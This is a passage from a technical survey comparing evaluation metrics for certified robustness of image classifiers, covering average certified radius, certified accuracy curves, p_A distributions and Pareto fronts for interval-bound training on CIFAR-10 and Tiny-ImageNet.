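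| 0.999 | 3.09 | 297 | 96 |

A small gain in p_A raises the radius about 14 times as much at 0.99 as at 0.6, but it raises the logarithm of the radius only 1.6 times as much. Raising p_A from 0.99 to 0.999 adds as much to the average radius as raising it from 0.60 to 0.85, but only as much to the average logarithm as raising it from 0.60 to 0.63. The logarithm reduces the bias toward high p_A but doesn't remove it, because its slope still grows without limit as p_A approaches 1.

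Uncertified inputs are the larger problem. They have a radius of zero, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so a single uncertified test input makes the average minus infinity. Every classifier in the CIFAR-10 comparison would receive that same score.

Leaving uncertified inputs out of the average radius would reward a classifier for failing on difficult ones. Mohapatra and colleagues reported the mean radius of correctly classified images alone. As the noise level σ rose from 0.12 to 3.00, this mean grew from 0.34 to 1.80, while accuracy, estimated by dividing ACR by this mean, fell from about 82% to 18%. The mean logarithm of the radius over certified inputs has the same weakness.

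Averaging log(r + c), where c is a positive constant, keeps the score finite but makes the ranking depend on c. In the two-class example with 100,000 samples, the classifier with p_A = 0.9 ranks above the constant classifier only if c is below about 1.25. A logarithmic average is therefore most informative when computed on certified inputs and reported with the share of inputs that have no certificate.

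### Replacing the average with a curve

Sun and colleagues propose two replacements. One, for when everyone uses the same N and α, is to report the best certified accuracy at each radius across noise levels. This suits an engineer who chooses a radius first and then looks for the best classifier at that radius. The next table applies this rule to their CIFAR-10 results for σ = 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0.

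| Method | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian training | 81.3% | 50.0% | 23.8% | 13.1% | 6.0% |
| MACER | 78.7% | 55.9% | 34.0% | 23.8% | 18.6% |
| SmoothAdv | 73.4% | 57.0% | 33.7% | 24.0% | 18.4% |
| Consistency | 75.8% | 57.5% | 35.9% | 22.9% | 16.6% |
| SmoothMix | 77.1% | 56.8% | 37.6% | 26.4% | 18.6% |
| CAT-RS | 76.3% | 58.8% | 38.5% | 27.1% | 19.3% |
| Easy-input training | 76.6% | 59.3% | 38.9% | 29.0% | 20.6% |

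Easy-input training leads at every radius except zero, including the intermediate radii omitted here, so the method built to exploit ACR also comes first under the metric proposed to replace it. One reason is that each radius can use a different noise level. The losses at small radii for σ = 1.0 don't appear in the comparison, because a network trained with σ = 0.25 does better there. The comparison therefore suggests that easy-input training is a good method for anyone who knows the required radius, but no single classifier achieves all the figures in a row.

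When N or α varies, Sun and colleagues suggest reporting the distribution of p_A, estimated with a large N such as 100,000. Suppose an engineer can test only 100 noisy copies per input and wants to certify a radius of 0.5 at σ = 1.0 and α = 0.01. This requires a p_A of about 0.81. For easy-input training, 31.6% of CIFAR-10 test images have a p_A of at least 0.81, so the expected certified accuracy is about 31.6%. The engineer can read this from the published distribution without running the network. The estimate is approximate because the vote count on 100 copies varies from draw to draw.

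One classifier is better than another under every N and α if, for every value p from 0.5 to 1, it has more inputs with p_A of at least p. This test avoids ACR's dependence on the number of samples, but it is often inconclusive. At σ = 0.5, easy-input training has the fewest images above any threshold below 0.75, yet the highest ACR. At a fixed σ, the distribution of p_A contains the same information as the certified accuracy curve, with the radius axis relabelled. If two curves cross, the distributions also cross and the test cannot rank the classifiers, which is the problem ACR was meant to solve.

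Distributions of p_A also aren't directly comparable across noise levels, because a p_A of 0.9 gives a radius of 0.32 at σ = 0.25 and 1.28 at σ = 1.0. A score based only on p_A counts every input with p_A below one half as a failure, but Delattre and colleagues point out that a certificate that also uses the runner-up's probability can give some of these inputs a positive radius.

### Later use of the proposals

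Sun, Mao and Vechev, three of the four researchers behind the critique, followed much of its advice in *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (December 2025). The paper's main tables list certified accuracy at each radius and no ACR. The method also makes the noise level σ a variable, as the critique recommended. The network that sets σ is smoothed too, and the final certified radius is the smaller of its radius and the classifier's, so σ stays the same throughout the certified region.

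On CIFAR-10, the fine-tuned system certified 45.3% of images at radius 0.5 and 6.7% at radius 2.0. Without fine-tuning, the same kind of classifier certified 49.5% and 0% at those radii with σ fixed at 0.5, and 32.2% and 4.9% with σ fixed at 1.0. Varying the noise extended the range of certified radii but reduced certified accuracy in the middle of that range.

In another experiment, the system chooses between separately trained classifiers. For large radii, it uses a network from the ACR critique, because that network had the best results there.

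Other researchers still use the average certified radius. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (September 2025) treats it as an important quantity alongside certified accuracy.

### A parallel critique of interval-based training

Papers on fixed-radius training with interval bounds usually report accuracy and certified accuracy at one l-infinity radius, rather than ACR. Each method has settings that trade accuracy against certified accuracy, but most papers report results for only one choice of settings. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos argue that comparing methods on these results can mislead, because the outcome depends on the trade-off chosen in each paper.

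They compare Pareto fronts instead. A method's Pareto front is the set of its results where neither accuracy nor certified accuracy can rise without the other falling. To find it, they ran an automated search of 300 training runs for each method and benchmark, guided by a fast verifier. They then checked a selection of the best networks with a slower, more precise verifier.

The next table compares one result from each front with the figures Mao and colleagues obtained in 2024 by tuning the same methods. Each cell gives accuracy and certified accuracy.

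| Method | CIFAR-10, 2/255: earlier | New search | Tiny-ImageNet, 1/255: earlier | New search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 67.5% / 56.0% | 69.2% / 56.0% | 26.8% / 19.8% | 32.1% / 21.6% |
| CROWN-IBP | 67.6% / 57.1% | 76.3% / 60.9% | 28.4% / 22.1% | 30.8% / 22.2% |
| SABR | 77.9% / 63.6% | 80.2% / 64.4% | 30.6% / 21.0% | 42.1% / 27.4% |
| MTL-IBP | 78.8% / 64.4% | 79.9% / 64.5% | 36.0% / 27.7% | 39.8% / 30.7% |

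Some of these gains from tuning are larger than those that papers report for new methods. On Tiny-ImageNet, MTL-IBP now certifies 2.5 points more than AD-CERT, the 2026 distillation method from an earlier section, at about the same accuracy. The search did not include AD-CERT, which might also improve with more tuning.

At both of these radii, SABR and MTL-IBP make up the combined front. SABR is generally better for high accuracy and MTL-IBP for high certified accuracy. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, all four methods contribute to the front and the differences are small. IBP, the oldest of them, reached 51.0% accuracy and 35.4% certified accuracy, compared with 54.2% and 35.3% for MTL-IBP. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that progress at large radii has stalled.

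They also criticize the common practice of tuning settings on the test set, which their own main experiments follow. When they tuned on a fifth of the CIFAR-10 training images instead, the fronts were worse for every method at 2/255 and almost always worse at 8/255. Holding out those images may have left fewer for training, which could explain part of the difference. Results also varied randomly between runs, and when they retrained the selected networks with three random seeds, some results that had been on the front fell behind others.
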